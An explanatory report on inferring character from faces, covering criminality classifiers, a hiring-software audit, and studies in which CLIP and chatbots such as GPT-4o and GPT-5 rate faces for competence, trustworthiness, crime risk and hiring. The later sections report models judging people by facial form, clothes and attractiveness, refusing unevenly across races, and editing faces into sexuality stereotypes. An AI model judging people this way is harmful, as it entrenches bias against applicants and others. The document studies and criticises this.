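If the photos were taken before the first job, the job could not have shaped them. Guenzel and colleagues have some such photos from school directories, but when they analysed that sample, they used LinkedIn photos for people without a directory photo and averaged the scores for people with both. An analysis of directory photos alone would be more informative. It would be better still to have a standardised photograph of each student at enrolment, along with their parents' income and, later, their actual salary.

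To test whether employers reward a look, researchers could ask strangers to rate how competent and outgoing each graduate looks, and add those ratings to the regression. They could also show recruiters the same application with different photos. Outcomes that don't depend on anyone seeing the person's face, such as marks on anonymous exams, would also help.

In the draft's data on test scores and grades, the conscientiousness score correlated with MBA grades at 0.09 for men and 0.07 for women. Guenzel and colleagues take such weak correlations as a sign that the photo scores add something that grades and tests miss. But the correlations don't settle much, because they would also be weak if the score had nothing to do with conscientiousness, or measured it only as well as in the Russian study.

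### Should employers use the scores?

The 2025 abstract called the method "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes" and said it might be harder to manipulate than a questionnaire. The 2026 abstract makes neither claim and warns about the method's growing use in screening. The body of the 2025 draft already said that the research was not meant to encourage employers to screen people this way.

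Guenzel and colleagues call the extraction of personality from faces "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form" because it judges people by features they can't easily change. They think an employer could adjust an algorithm to produce equal outcomes across races and sexes. They are more troubled by screening within a group, such as rejecting a white man because other white men with similar faces have less desirable personalities. They write that this would violate his autonomy and give people less reason to improve, since someone who became more conscientious might still have the same face.

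This objection assumes that the scores come from facial morphology, which the study doesn't establish. If they come from lighting, angle and grooming, applicants can easily change these to raise their scores, and will do so once they learn what works. Such scores would be less unfair to people whose facial structure would otherwise count against them, but would favour applicants who can pay for a good photo or for advice on how to pose.

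### An audit of a hiring product

Retorio, a company in Munich, describes its software as a tool for early screening of video applications and for staff assessments and training. Its developers say it analyses voice, language, gestures and facial expressions to build a personality profile. HireVue, an American competitor, has stopped using facial analysis.

Reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested the product in 2021, and the broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) explains how. They made several hundred video clips, changing one factor at a time. In some, an actress wore different outfits but answered interview questions with the same words and manner. For others, the reporters filmed a varied group of people and altered the recordings digitally.

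Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that an actress scored lower on conscientiousness when she wore glasses and much lower on neuroticism when she wore a headscarf. Changes to the background and brightness of the picture also affected people's scores.

The digitally altered clips are the stronger evidence. No actress can repeat a performance exactly, so a small change in her voice or expression could account for part of the difference in her scores between two outfits. When the reporters put a bookshelf behind someone in an existing recording, only the background changed. A person's conscientiousness doesn't depend on what is behind them, so at least some of the scores must have been wrong. The test doesn't show how accurate Retorio's scores are on average, and the company may have changed its software since 2021.

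Retorio replied that such things also play a part in a normal job interview. That is probably true, since recruiters notice glasses and backgrounds too. But if the software reacts to glasses because people do, it measures only "apparent personality", like Chen and colleagues' model. The company's customers also hope to avoid the prejudices of human interviewers, and a program that reproduces those prejudices would apply them to every applicant.

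In an article on downes.ca, a Retorio client named Gray defended the software differently, asking whether people judge character better or worse than it does. That's a fair question, but the broadcaster's test can't answer it because nobody showed the same clips to recruiters. Applicants at Gray's company had to pass this stage before a skills test and a live interview, so someone with a low score might never get the chance to correct a bad impression.

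Public audits of this kind remain rare, and recent research on AI interviews has often focused on other questions. Lau et al. (2026) studied how an avatar interviewer's appearance affected applicants' views of the AI's decisions, using a short simulated job interview with about 220 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Technical University of Munich's *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color* reports that the avatar's gender and skin colour made a difference. The researchers varied the interviewer's appearance and not the applicant's, so the study doesn't show whether current products still react to glasses.

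## What did the classifiers of criminality learn?

A criminal record seems a more reliable label than a personality score because it comes from an official file. Classifiers trained on such records have some of the highest reported accuracies of any face-judging models. Wu and Zhang (2016) described the best-known example in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, which they later reissued with a reply to their critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*.

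The dataset contained 1,856 identity-style photos of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. The 730 photos of criminals came from the police. Of these, 330 had appeared in public notices for wanted suspects, and a city police department provided the rest in confidence. The 1,126 photos of non-criminals came from the web. Most were portraits that organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken for their websites.

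Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, reduced it to an 80-by-80 greyscale image, and gave all the images the same distribution of brightness. They trained four kinds of classifier. A neural network did best, with an accuracy of 89.5% and an AUC of 95%. Labelling every face "non-criminal" would have been 61% accurate.

### Smiles

Wu and Zhang then searched for the most informative parts of the face and chose three measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the AUC each measurement would reach alone if its values followed bell curves with the averages and variances Wu and Zhang report.

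| Measurement | Criminals | Non-criminals | AUC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the upper lip | 0.58 | 0.49 | 68% |
| Angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth | 0.30 | 0.39 | 69% |
| Distance between the inner corners of the eyes | 0.39 | 0.41 | 55% |

A faint smile among the non-criminals would produce both differences at the mouth. *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the 2017 course Calling Bullshit, points out that smiling moves the corners of the mouth apart and straightens the upper lip. The distance between the eyes, which a smile hardly changes, has almost the same average in both groups. But Wu and Zhang's measure of how much two distributions differ, which also counts differences in spread, is 0.30 for the eyes, close to the 0.32 and 0.39 for the mouth. So smiling explains the clearest differences, though it may not explain all of them.

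In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov placed the study in the history of physiognomy and argued that such models are deeply flawed. Todorov also wrote in Scientific American that the facial expressions in the sample photos obviously differed, and that the "criminals" wore T-shirts while the "non-criminals" wore suits.

In their reply, Wu and Zhang say they controlled for expressions such as smiling, though not for faint ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, only a more relaxed look, and Wu and Zhang suggest that the disagreement over whether these faces are smiling may be cultural. But a relaxed look is also an expression. If the classifier detected that look, it learned how the men felt or posed in front of the camera rather than the stable shape of their faces.

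Other evidence suggests that expression matters. *The face of crime* (Sheldon, Corcoran and Trent, 2021) compared photos of convicted criminals with those of matched controls and found that the two sets differed in apparent happiness.

### Collars and social class

The white collars are a weaker objection, because Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures before training and published the full portraits only as illustrations. However, the paper says the crops included the upper neck, where a trace of collar can remain, as Rasmussen and colleagues found in pictures of Danish politicians. Calling Bullshit nevertheless accepts that the cropping removed the collars.

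The collars also suggest that the two groups differed in social class, which cropping can't fix. Roughly half of the non-criminals had university degrees, and Wu and Zhang had no information about the social class of the men in the police photos. They apologised for this and speculated that accuracy would drop if they could control for class. Since income and way of life affect how a face looks, a lawyer and a poor man with a theft conviction may look different whatever their characters.

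### Checks that could not detect the problem

Wu and Zhang ran several tests for possible errors. In one, they randomly assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" and retrained the classifiers, whose accuracy fell to 48%. They concluded that only an "intrinsic separability" of the two sets could explain the original result.

The test can't support that conclusion. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the faces and the source of each photo, so a classifier that had learned only to tell police photos from company portraits would fall to about 50% accuracy too. The test also doesn't rule out overfitting, though Wu and Zhang thought it did. Even a badly overfitted classifier scores about 50% on new photos with random labels.

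They also added visible noise to the pictures to mask any traces of particular cameras. The network's accuracy dropped from 89.5% to 76.9%. The noise may have hidden details of the faces, or the network may have relied partly on those traces. The lower accuracy is still well above 61%, but the network could have been relying on smiles, which this kind of noise doesn't hide.

A classifier that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth reached 84% accuracy without noise. Wu and Zhang argue that such points don't depend on the camera. A camera's electronic traces don't affect the points, but their positions still change with expression, head tilt and camera distance.

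### How two sources give away the answer

The same weakness is easier to see in *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect* (2020), in which Hashemi and Hall reported an accuracy of 97%. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, went through its data in detail. The 5,000 "criminal" faces were police mugshots from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the 5,000 "non-criminal" faces came from five other collections. Hashemi and Hall cropped all the photos to the face, made them greyscale and resized them to 128 by 128 pixels, so they looked comparable. But the two groups still differed completely in how the pictures had been made:

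| | "Criminal" photos | "Non-criminal" photos |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera recorded | Printed photographs | Living people |
| Camera | The same model throughout | Various |
| File format | PNG, which keeps all detail | JPG, which discards some |
| Colour | Greyscale from the start | Converted from colour by the researchers |

During training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. If criminals did have slightly narrower jaws on average, jaw width would help the network classify some photos but mislead it on many others. A texture that appears in every scanned print and in no photo of a living person helps it classify every photo, so training makes the network rely on the texture.

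The texture can be too faint for a person to notice. Digital cameras leave a characteristic pattern of noise in their pictures, which forensic analysts use to identify the camera. Resizing a picture and removing its colour may not erase such traces. Lighting, camera distance and expression can also differ between the sources.

Testing on new photos doesn't reveal the shortcut, because the new photos come from the same two sources. The texture works as well on them as on the training photos, so the researchers see high accuracy even on faces that were not in the training set.

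Some of the people in the test images may also have appeared in the training images. NIST lists 3,248 images of 1,573 people in its mugshot collection, many of them side views, and Bowyer and colleagues could not explain how Hashemi and Hall obtained 5,000 front views. If the 5,000 images came from those 1,573 people, each person appeared about three times on average, and the network could have classified some test images correctly by recognising the people in them.

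Bowyer and colleagues used a much simpler program to show how easy the task is. They took 1,721 front-view mugshots from the NIST collection and 1,721 photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of pictures from the web. The program counted the directions of edges in small patches of each photo, and a standard classifier learned to use these counts to tell the two collections apart. It correctly classified 95.9% of the photos held back for testing.

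They then gave the same classifier 689 portraits from a third collection, FERET, whose subjects they expected to include almost no convicted criminals. It labelled 63% of them criminal. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this kind of check to anyone who makes such a claim, and neither Wu and Zhang nor Hashemi and Hall had run it.

The experiment proves that a classifier can reach an accuracy in the high nineties without any information about crime. It doesn't prove that Hashemi and Hall's network used the same shortcut. Photos in Labeled Faces in the Wild vary in pose and expression, whereas Hashemi and Hall selected neutral, front-facing faces, so Bowyer and colleagues' classifier had an easier task in that respect.

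Hashemi and Hall noticed the difference in sources, wrote that it might have "slightly contributed" to the result, and warned against generalising from the 97%. Bowyer and colleagues think it far more likely that the network used only such differences, and the original study contains no evidence against this.

The study's withdrawal did not settle this dispute. The *Retraction Note* (Hashemi and Hall, 2020) gives only one reason, that the researchers had not asked their ethics committee for approval before using human biometric data. It doesn't mention the photo sources or the accuracy.

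### Why 97% should worry the researchers

If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, an accuracy of 97% means their averages are 3.8 standard deviations apart, and Wu and Zhang's AUC of 95% means they are about 2.4 apart. The average heights of men and women differ by a little under two standard deviations. If the classifiers detected criminality, criminals' faces would have to differ from other people's more clearly than men's heights differ from women's, without anyone having noticed before.

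Errors in the labels make such a score even less believable. Suppose 10% of the people labelled non-criminal had committed a crime without being caught, and 5% of those labelled criminal were innocent. If the two groups were the same size, a perfect detector of who had committed a crime would agree with the labels only 92.5% of the time. A classifier that reached 97% on these labels would have to be using something other than whether a person had committed a crime.

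For this reason, Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study in which all the images for each label come from a different source. They suggest more convincing designs for researchers who still want to test the idea. Researchers could compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or crop two similar-looking people from the same group photo, so that both faces share a camera, a file format and much of the lighting.

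An experiment with human judges had the same flaw. Bowyer and colleagues describe a study by Valla and colleagues in which people could sometimes tell criminals from non-criminals, but the criminals' pictures were mugshots and the others were photos of students on campus. In a later study with photos from a single source, people did only slightly better than chance.

### What a conviction records

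Even if someone solved the source problem and built a classifier that predicted convictions perfectly, it would not measure a tendency to commit crime. A conviction requires a law against the act, police who investigate it, and a court that finds the person guilty, and these all vary for reasons unrelated to the person's character.

The labels in these studies don't consistently record convictions. Wu and Zhang call the men in their police photos convicted criminals, but 330 of them were wanted suspects. Hashemi and Hall's label was weaker, since American police take a mugshot when they arrest someone, before any trial. Sarah Lageson, a criminologist at Rutgers, told the journalist Keegan (2023), in *Special Database 18*, that mugshots are "just a reflection of who a police officer has decided to arrest". Keegan also asked NIST what it meant by saying that the people in its mugshots had "criminal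 records". The agency referred him to the FBI, which had supplied the pictures. He found that 175 of the people were minors, two of them aged 12, and NIST paused distribution of the collection to remove them.

Some convictions are also mistaken. About 95% of American convictions follow a plea deal. According to figures that Bowyer and colleagues quote, 15% of the people whom courts later cleared had pleaded guilty, as had 66% of those cleared of drug crimes.

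Appearance can influence the courts. Medical Xpress' *The trustworthiness of an inmate's face may seal his fate* (2015) describes a study of Florida inmates in which those whose faces looked less trustworthy to observers were more likely to have been sentenced to death. The pattern held even among inmates who were later exonerated. The study concerns sentences, not verdicts, and Wu and Zhang's photos come from a different legal system. Still, if judges or jurors treat some faces more harshly, a classifier trained on their decisions may learn which faces they distrust. Calling Bullshit describes this as the difference between looking "convictable" and being criminal.

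Wu and Zhang later called their use of convictions as ground truth "a serious oversight". They also argued that trained experts could produce unbiased labels, and that machine learning could then help to correct human prejudice. This could work in principle, but only if the experts knew who had committed crimes, whether or not the police had caught them, and nobody had that information about the men in these photos.

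Bowyer and colleagues go further, arguing that no labelling could make sense. They imagine five photos of one man: before he has thought of crime, after he has planned one, after he has committed it, in prison, and after his release. Anyone who labels all five "criminal" must believe people are born criminals, as the nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso did. Changing the label partway through would mean believing that planning a crime, committing it or being convicted alters the face. Changes in the law create a similar problem. For example, American states made marital rape a crime only between the 1970s and the 1990s.

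This is a strong argument against the idea that a face reveals a criminal nature, but it doesn't rule out predicting convictions from faces with some accuracy. Young men are convicted more often than old women, so a model that used only age and sex would beat chance in the general population, though it couldn't distinguish one young man from another.

### The Harrisburg announcement

In a 2020 press release, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that could supposedly identify criminals from a photo of the face alone. The university said the software was 80% accurate, had "no racial bias", and was meant to help police prevent crime.

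More than 1,000 researchers and other experts signed an open letter against the paper, which was due to appear in a Springer Nature book series. In the letter, quoted by Legal IT Insider, they argued that no such system could be free of racial bias, "because the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased". Predictive Analytics World reports that Springer Nature then confirmed it would not publish the paper. The university deleted the press release and said the faculty were updating the paper to address the concerns.

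The letter's argument applies whatever photos the researchers used. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, criminal records reflect that difference. A classifier judged against those records can make equally few errors for both groups and still reproduce the difference.

Wu and Zhang opposed any practical use of their method, partly because criminals are rare. They took China's crime rate to be 0.36% and their classifier's false-alarm rate to be 7%. Among 100,000 men, the classifier would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,970 of the others, so only 4.4% of the men flagged would be criminals. Even that figure assumes the classifier works as well on the street as it did on two sets of photos from different sources.

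### Claims still in circulation

People have continued to make such claims despite these criticisms. Andrews and colleagues describe a study by Kabir and colleagues that sorted faces from the web into normal, autistic, drug-addicted and criminal, with a reported accuracy of 89.5%. The study doesn't explain how anyone decided which faces were criminal. Andrews and colleagues also cite Faception, a product marketed to defence contractors, which its makers advertise as able to detect terrorism, paedophilia and "bingo playing" from a face.

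The Calipers' online essay *Deep Physiognomy* (2025) promises to read "the Gay, the Crook, and the Japanese" and announces a "golden age of physiognomy". Its author expects general-purpose AI models to read the faces, although consumer apps still refused such requests when the essay appeared. If a chatbot does answer, the user doesn't have to collect any mugshots, which makes the source of its judgment even harder to trace.

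## How do chatbots and image-language models judge faces?

Kosinski, Wu and Zhang, and Kachur and colleagues each chose a label, collected photos with that label, and trained a model to predict it. A chatbot that accepts photos can judge faces without this training. It is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and has learned to connect them from huge collections of pictures and writing. If a user shows it two strangers and asks which is more competent, its answers tend to match people's first impressions.

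### Impressions learned from captions

Researchers have studied how a model acquires these impressions in CLIP, an older vision-language model with freely available versions. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks on captioned images from the web until each image's list is more similar to its own caption's list than to those of other captions. This training requires no ratings of trustworthiness. If caption writers tend to call smiling faces "friendly", CLIP will link smiles with that word.

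Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, measured such links in 43 versions of CLIP. They scored a face on a trait by comparing it with two opposite descriptions:

score = cos(i, t₊) − cos(i, t₋)

Here i is the list for the image, t₊ is the list for a text such as "a photo of someone who is outgoing", and t₋ is the list for the same text with "shy" in place of "outgoing". The cosine (cos) measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Wolfe and colleagues scored 1,004 computer-generated faces on 34 attributes and correlated the scores with average ratings from at least 30 people per face.

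Some of the versions differed in how many captioned images they were trained on. The table shows the average correlation with people's ratings for each amount of training data.

| Attribute | 80 million images | 407 million | 2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
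| Liberal | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Wolfe and colleagues conclude that human-like impressions of invisible qualities, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, emerge only with the largest dataset. This is true of trustworthiness, but the smaller datasets already produced a clear match for "gay" and "smart", and the match for "liberal" weakened with more data. The trustworthiness results also varied widely among the versions trained on the largest dataset, with the best reaching 0.59.

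CLIP matched people's average ratings more closely on attributes that people agreed about, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 between human agreement and the closeness of the match. Agreement predicted the match better than the amount of data did. Part of this link is unavoidable, because when raters disagree about who looks "dorky", their average rating is noisy and no model can match it closely. The rest is consistent with CLIP learning an impression from captions when enough caption writers share it.

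### Smiles, lighting and pose

CLIP responds to passing cues as well as to the face itself. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested one version on 18,000 computer-generated images in which age, race, gender, smiling, lighting and head angle varied independently. It compared pairs of images that differed in only one of these and measured how much the scores for words such as "friendly" changed.

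Changing the smile affected the scores more than changing the age did, and changing the lighting affected them about as much as changing the age. Swapping one face for another of the same race and gender had the largest effect. This ranking depends partly on the size of the edits, since no common unit exists for comparing a broader smile with ten added years of age.

A smile raised CLIP's scores for favourable words and lowered those for unfavourable ones. Lighting and head angle raised or lowered both together, so they affected how strongly CLIP linked a face with trait words in general but had little effect on how favourably it judged the face.

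The effect of smiling differed between groups. Among the least smiling faces, those of Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group, and among the most smiling faces they had the highest. An audit that used only frowning photos would therefore find the opposite bias from one that used only smiling photos. Hausladen and colleagues found the patterns for Black women much harder to see in two collections of ordinary photos, where expression, lighting and pose varied freely.

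### Thirteen experiments with altered faces

CLIP only matches images with text, whereas chatbots answer questions. Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025), in *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate 120 photos of real people on 13 traits. Human ratings of faces mostly vary along two dimensions, one close to trustworthiness and the other to dominance, and the chatbots' ratings did too. The chatbots' first dimension was almost identical to that of people from 11 world regions, but their second was not similar to any region's. The paper gives the same regional figures for Gemini and Claude, which suggests a copying error.

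*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports a more controlled test, using computer-generated faces from earlier psychological research. In that research, people rated many faces, and the researchers used a statistical model to find which features of shape and skin texture went with looking competent or trustworthy. They then altered ten faces step by step to vary each of these impressions.

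Lehr and colleagues paired versions of the same face that were two, four or six standard deviations apart, giving 30 pairs for each dimension. In the first experiment, GPT-4o judged each pair 20 times. It had to pick the more competent face in half the trials and the more incompetent one in the other half. Each face came first equally often, so a model that always picked the first picture would score 50%.

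The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the face that people's ratings would predict.

| What GPT-4o judged | Trials | All pairs | Six apart | Four apart | Two apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 600 | 87.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| Trustworthiness | 600 | 72.7% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Traits related to competence | 1,080 | 74.6% | 85.6% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Traits related to trustworthiness | 1,080 | 73.3% | 91.4% | 71.7% | 56.9% |
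| Trustworthiness of monkeys | 150 | 66.0% | – | – | – |
| Serious crimes | 540 | 68.7% | 91.1% | 62.2% | 52.8% |
| Hiring and investment | 540 | 75.2% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 48.3% |

The related traits included "lazy" and "smart" for competence and "selfish" and "warm" for trustworthiness. The crime questions were about which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking, or to defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme. In the last experiment, GPT-4o had to choose whom to hire as president of a large university, whose start-up to fund, and whom to trust with a retirement portfolio.

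Six further experiments repeated the competence questions and the hiring and investment questions with three newer chatbots.

| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, two apart | Hiring and investment, all pairs | Hiring and investment, two apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 70.0% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
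| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.5% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

All three newer models relied on faces more consistently than GPT-4o did when giving hiring and investment advice, although Lehr and colleagues had thought that better reasoning might make them less likely to judge by faces.

### What the altered faces isolate

The two faces in a pair were versions of the same computer-generated person, so clothing, background and camera could not explain the choices. The study is therefore good evidence that chatbots respond to the form of a face, which audits of profile photos have rarely shown for other models. The paired faces may still differ in expression, because changing a face's shape to make it look trustworthy could slightly lift the corners of the mouth.

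It is also unclear which impression the models used. Lehr and colleagues note that people see the competent-looking faces as more masculine too. A chatbot that picks the more "competent" face as university president may be choosing it because it looks more masculine. That would be a gender bias that a test with men's and women's names would miss.

The models probably didn't recognise the pictures from their training data. When Lehr and colleagues showed GPT-4o each human face and asked where the picture came from, it never named the source. It also did worse on similar pairs than on dissimilar ones, which would be odd if it had memorised a label for each picture.

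The monkey experiment was meant to settle this point, since nobody is likely to have published character ratings of these macaques alongside their photos, apart from one study that rated them as mean or nice. GPT-4o called the "nice" monkey more trustworthy in 66% of trials, and Lehr and colleagues report that this would almost never happen by chance. But their test treats all 150 trials as independent, when they were six repetitions of 25 pairs. If GPT-4o gave the same answer every time it saw a pair, there were only 25 independent results, and a split this uneven would happen by chance more than one time in ten. The pairs also came from just ten photos.

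The same problem affects the other experiments, but the main result still holds. On the competence questions, GPT-4o favoured the expected face in all ten of the pairs that were furthest apart. If it had been equally likely to favour either face in each pair, the chance of that would be one in 1,024.

### Are chatbots more biased than people?

Lehr and colleagues used earlier human ratings of the same faces to estimate that people would choose the more competent-looking face in about 63% of trials. GPT-4o chose it in 87.8%. When GPT-4o rated some of the faces on a nine-point scale, how much a face had been altered explained 81% of the variation in its ratings but only 3.6% of the variation in people's.

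These comparisons set one model's repeated answers against the answers of many people who disagree with one another. A single person might be nearly as consistent as GPT-4o but hold a different view of who looks competent. Lehr and colleagues call the figures demonstrations, not precise comparisons, and leave open how much of the gap comes from stronger bias and how much from more uniform answers.

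Uniformity still matters in practice. An applicant who fails with one recruiter may do well with another, but not if both rely on the same chatbot.

The percentages also don't show how much weight a chatbot gives to a face. In the hiring questions, the candidates differed only in their faces, so even a faint preference that a CV might completely outweigh could produce a score near 100% if the model applied it every time.

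### When the model may answer "cannot tell"

The questions encouraged the models to judge. The models had to choose one of two faces, and the prompts told them to go with their instincts if they were unsure. Lehr and colleagues say researchers should repeat the tests without that instruction and under more realistic conditions. For the crime questions, they tried a larger set and kept only those GPT-4o would answer, so the 68.7% doesn't show how often the model would refuse to say who looks like a murderer.

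*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) showed eight models 1,505 cropped faces from real photos and asked 38 multiple-choice questions about hiring, law and healthcare. The models could usually choose "Cannot tell". This counted as the correct answer to the many questions that could not be answered from the photo, such as whether the person was a doctor or a nurse, or looked more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian.

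Llama 3.2 Vision gave an unsupported answer to 99.0% of the questions about roles and status, and LLaVA 1.6 to 82.2%, but Ovis2.5 did so for only 5.4% and GPT-5.2 for 6.9%. In the other study, GPT-5 chose the more competent-looking face in 97.0% of the forced choices about hiring and investment. The two studies used different questions, photos and model versions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the wording of a question strongly affects whether a chatbot states its impression of a face.

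GPT-5.2 did worse on the hiring questions as a whole, answering 67.4% correctly. Most of these questions described the person as qualified and offered only definite answers, and the favourable answer counted as correct. Refusals may explain part of the shortfall, because Khazaie and colleagues marked any reply that matched none of the options as wrong.

A model that picks "Cannot tell" in a multiple-choice test may still describe people by their looks when it writes freely. InternVL3 answered 88.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but another language model flagged 10.0% of its free-text answers as biased, compared with 1.8% of GPT-5.2's. Some free-text questions invited biased answers, for example by asking what mistaken concerns a security officer might have about the person, so a flagged answer doesn't always endorse the stereotype.

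Neither study tested the case that matters most to employers, in which a chatbot reads a full application with a photo attached and never mentions the face. The face could still influence the recommendation, even if the chatbot answers "cannot tell" when asked to judge a face directly.

### Clothes, beards and make-up

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) looked for the hidden cues in such judgments by editing one feature at a time. They generated 500 faces with neutral expressions and made about 50 altered versions of each, with changes such as a beard, glasses, a tattoo or different clothes. People checked 90% of the images by hand. Six freely available models then chose one word from each of several pairs, such as "wealthy" and "poor", for nearly 16,000 of the images.

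Clothing had the largest effect, followed by facial hair, make-up and eyewear. Each raised the chance of the favourable word by about four or five percentage points on average, but the effect differed much more between judgments. Across all the edits, the chance of "stylish" rose by about 24 points and that of "wealthy" by 11, while the chances of "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy" hardly changed.

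The effect of a garment depended on who wore it. Smart casual clothes raised favourable answers by 8 points for young faces and 17 for elderly ones. The gain may have been larger for elderly faces because the models gave less favourable answers for elderly people, as well as obese people, before any edit.

In the analysis, 15 of the 34 cues account for almost 80% of the total shift. Kolli and colleagues therefore describe the bias as concentrated in a few cues, but 15 cues would have accounted for 44% even if all 34 had been equally strong. The clothing result is less certain than the others because the models saw the whole body in those images and only the head and shoulders in the rest.

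Changes in grooming barely affected whether these six models called someone trustworthy, whereas in Lehr and colleagues' study, changes in facial form strongly affected GPT-4o's answer. The models differ between the studies, and Kolli and colleagues did not vary smiles, but the cues a chatbot uses seem to depend on the trait it is judging. An audit could therefore find that a model doesn't use glasses to judge honesty, yet miss that it uses clothes to judge wealth.

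Newer models are not always more affected by appearance. The same edits changed the judgments of Google's Gemma 4 less than those of Gemma 3, with shifts 42% smaller for wealth and looks. In contrast, GPT-5's judgments depended more on faces than GPT-4o's did.

### The attractiveness halo

People tend to assume that attractive people are also kind, clever and successful, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo. In *Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect*, Yonemitsu and Imano (2026) report that generative AI also consistently rated attractive faces as more intelligent, trustworthy and sociable. Kolli and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Gulati and colleagues in which multimodal chatbots associated digitally beautified faces with more positive traits. The strength of the association varied with gender, age and race.

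Beautifying a face changes many things at once, including skin, eyes and apparent age, so these results don't identify a particular cue. But they suggest another explanation for the results of the competence and trustworthiness experiments, since some of the altered faces there may simply have been better-looking.

Attractiveness also affects the training of image generators. Companies improve these generators by asking people which of two pictures they prefer and training a second model, called a reward model, to predict the answers. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people ranked images with more attractive faces higher, and that reward models and public rankings of image generators inherited this preference. Generators trained on these preferences then produced more attractive and more similar faces. A company could therefore raise its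 ranking just by making the people in its pictures more attractive.

Wolfe and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, an image generator. Of the 34 attributes, its pictures matched people's idea of "attractive" best and their idea of "trustworthy" worst. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) reports that chatbots systematically overrate beauty when they judge it directly.

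### Developers' rules and uneven refusals

Developers have known about the problem for years. In 2023, Be My Eyes, an app that describes images to blind people, suspended its descriptions of faces. According to Wolfe and colleagues, the worry was that GPT-4, which powered the feature, "would say things it shouldn't about people's faces", for example about gender or emotional state. OpenAI disabled facial analysis in GPT-4.

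A restriction in one product doesn't necessarily cover others. Gürkan and colleagues report that OpenAI had said it no longer allowed personal judgments from facial images, but an app called FacialAnalyzer remained available to the public. Through OpenAI's interface for programmers, GPT-4 Turbo also rated the researchers' 120 faces on traits such as trustworthiness.

Lehr and colleagues argue that developers have trained their models to avoid bias only where they expect scrutiny. They point to earlier research in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not favour male applicants for them. Its developers had apparently dealt with gender in hiring but not with faces. Lehr and colleagues recommend adding faces to developers' routine tests and keeping facial images out of high-stakes decisions.

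When models do refuse, they may refuse more often for some racial groups than for others. *VISTA* (2026) compared six models and found that four answered almost every question about people in photos. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of such questions about Asian people but 35.4% of those about Black people. Asked what positive qualities a Black person in a photo had, LLaVA-NeXT described the person's features approvingly, while InternVL2 added that nobody can infer personality from an image.

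### Refusing to guess, agreeing to edit

A model that refuses to judge a face may still show the same stereotype in another task. Datta and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Google whether the person in each of 150 computer-generated portraits was gay or straight, and both consistently refused to answer. When shown two people and asked who was more likely to be gay, the models refused more than 90% of the time.

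The researchers then asked image-editing models from the same companies to make 1,002 computer-generated faces look gay or straight, combined with one of four racial identities. Google's model refused almost none of these requests. OpenAI's still refused 17% to 30% after five attempts, depending on the collection of faces. It refused requests for "gay" faces more often than requests for "straight" ones, and it sometimes refused a request that it accepted on another try.

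Classifiers trained on the edited images could tell the gay set from the straight set with 83% to 88% accuracy. Cropping the images to the face left the accuracy at 85%, so the background doesn't explain it. When Datta and colleagues split one of the sets in two and trained classifiers to tell the halves apart, accuracy stayed close to 50%.

A request to make someone "look gay" is a request for a visible difference, so the high accuracy mostly confirms that the models followed the instruction. Datta and colleagues suggest that a model could have complied and still produced two sets that looked the same, but that is hard to imagine. The features the models changed are more informative than the accuracy.

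To find out, Datta and colleagues trained another classifier on the edited images, using CLIP to describe them. They then applied Integrated Gradients, the heat-map method that gives each pixel a share of the score. Hair accounted for about 49% of the score for female-presenting faces and 22% to 27% for male-presenting ones. The eyes, nose and mouth together accounted for less than 3%. These shares describe the separate classifier, which may rely on different cues from those the editing models changed most. They may also partly reflect area, since hair and skin fill more of a portrait than eyes do. Still, the result for female-presenting faces fits an old stereotype about lesbians and short hair.

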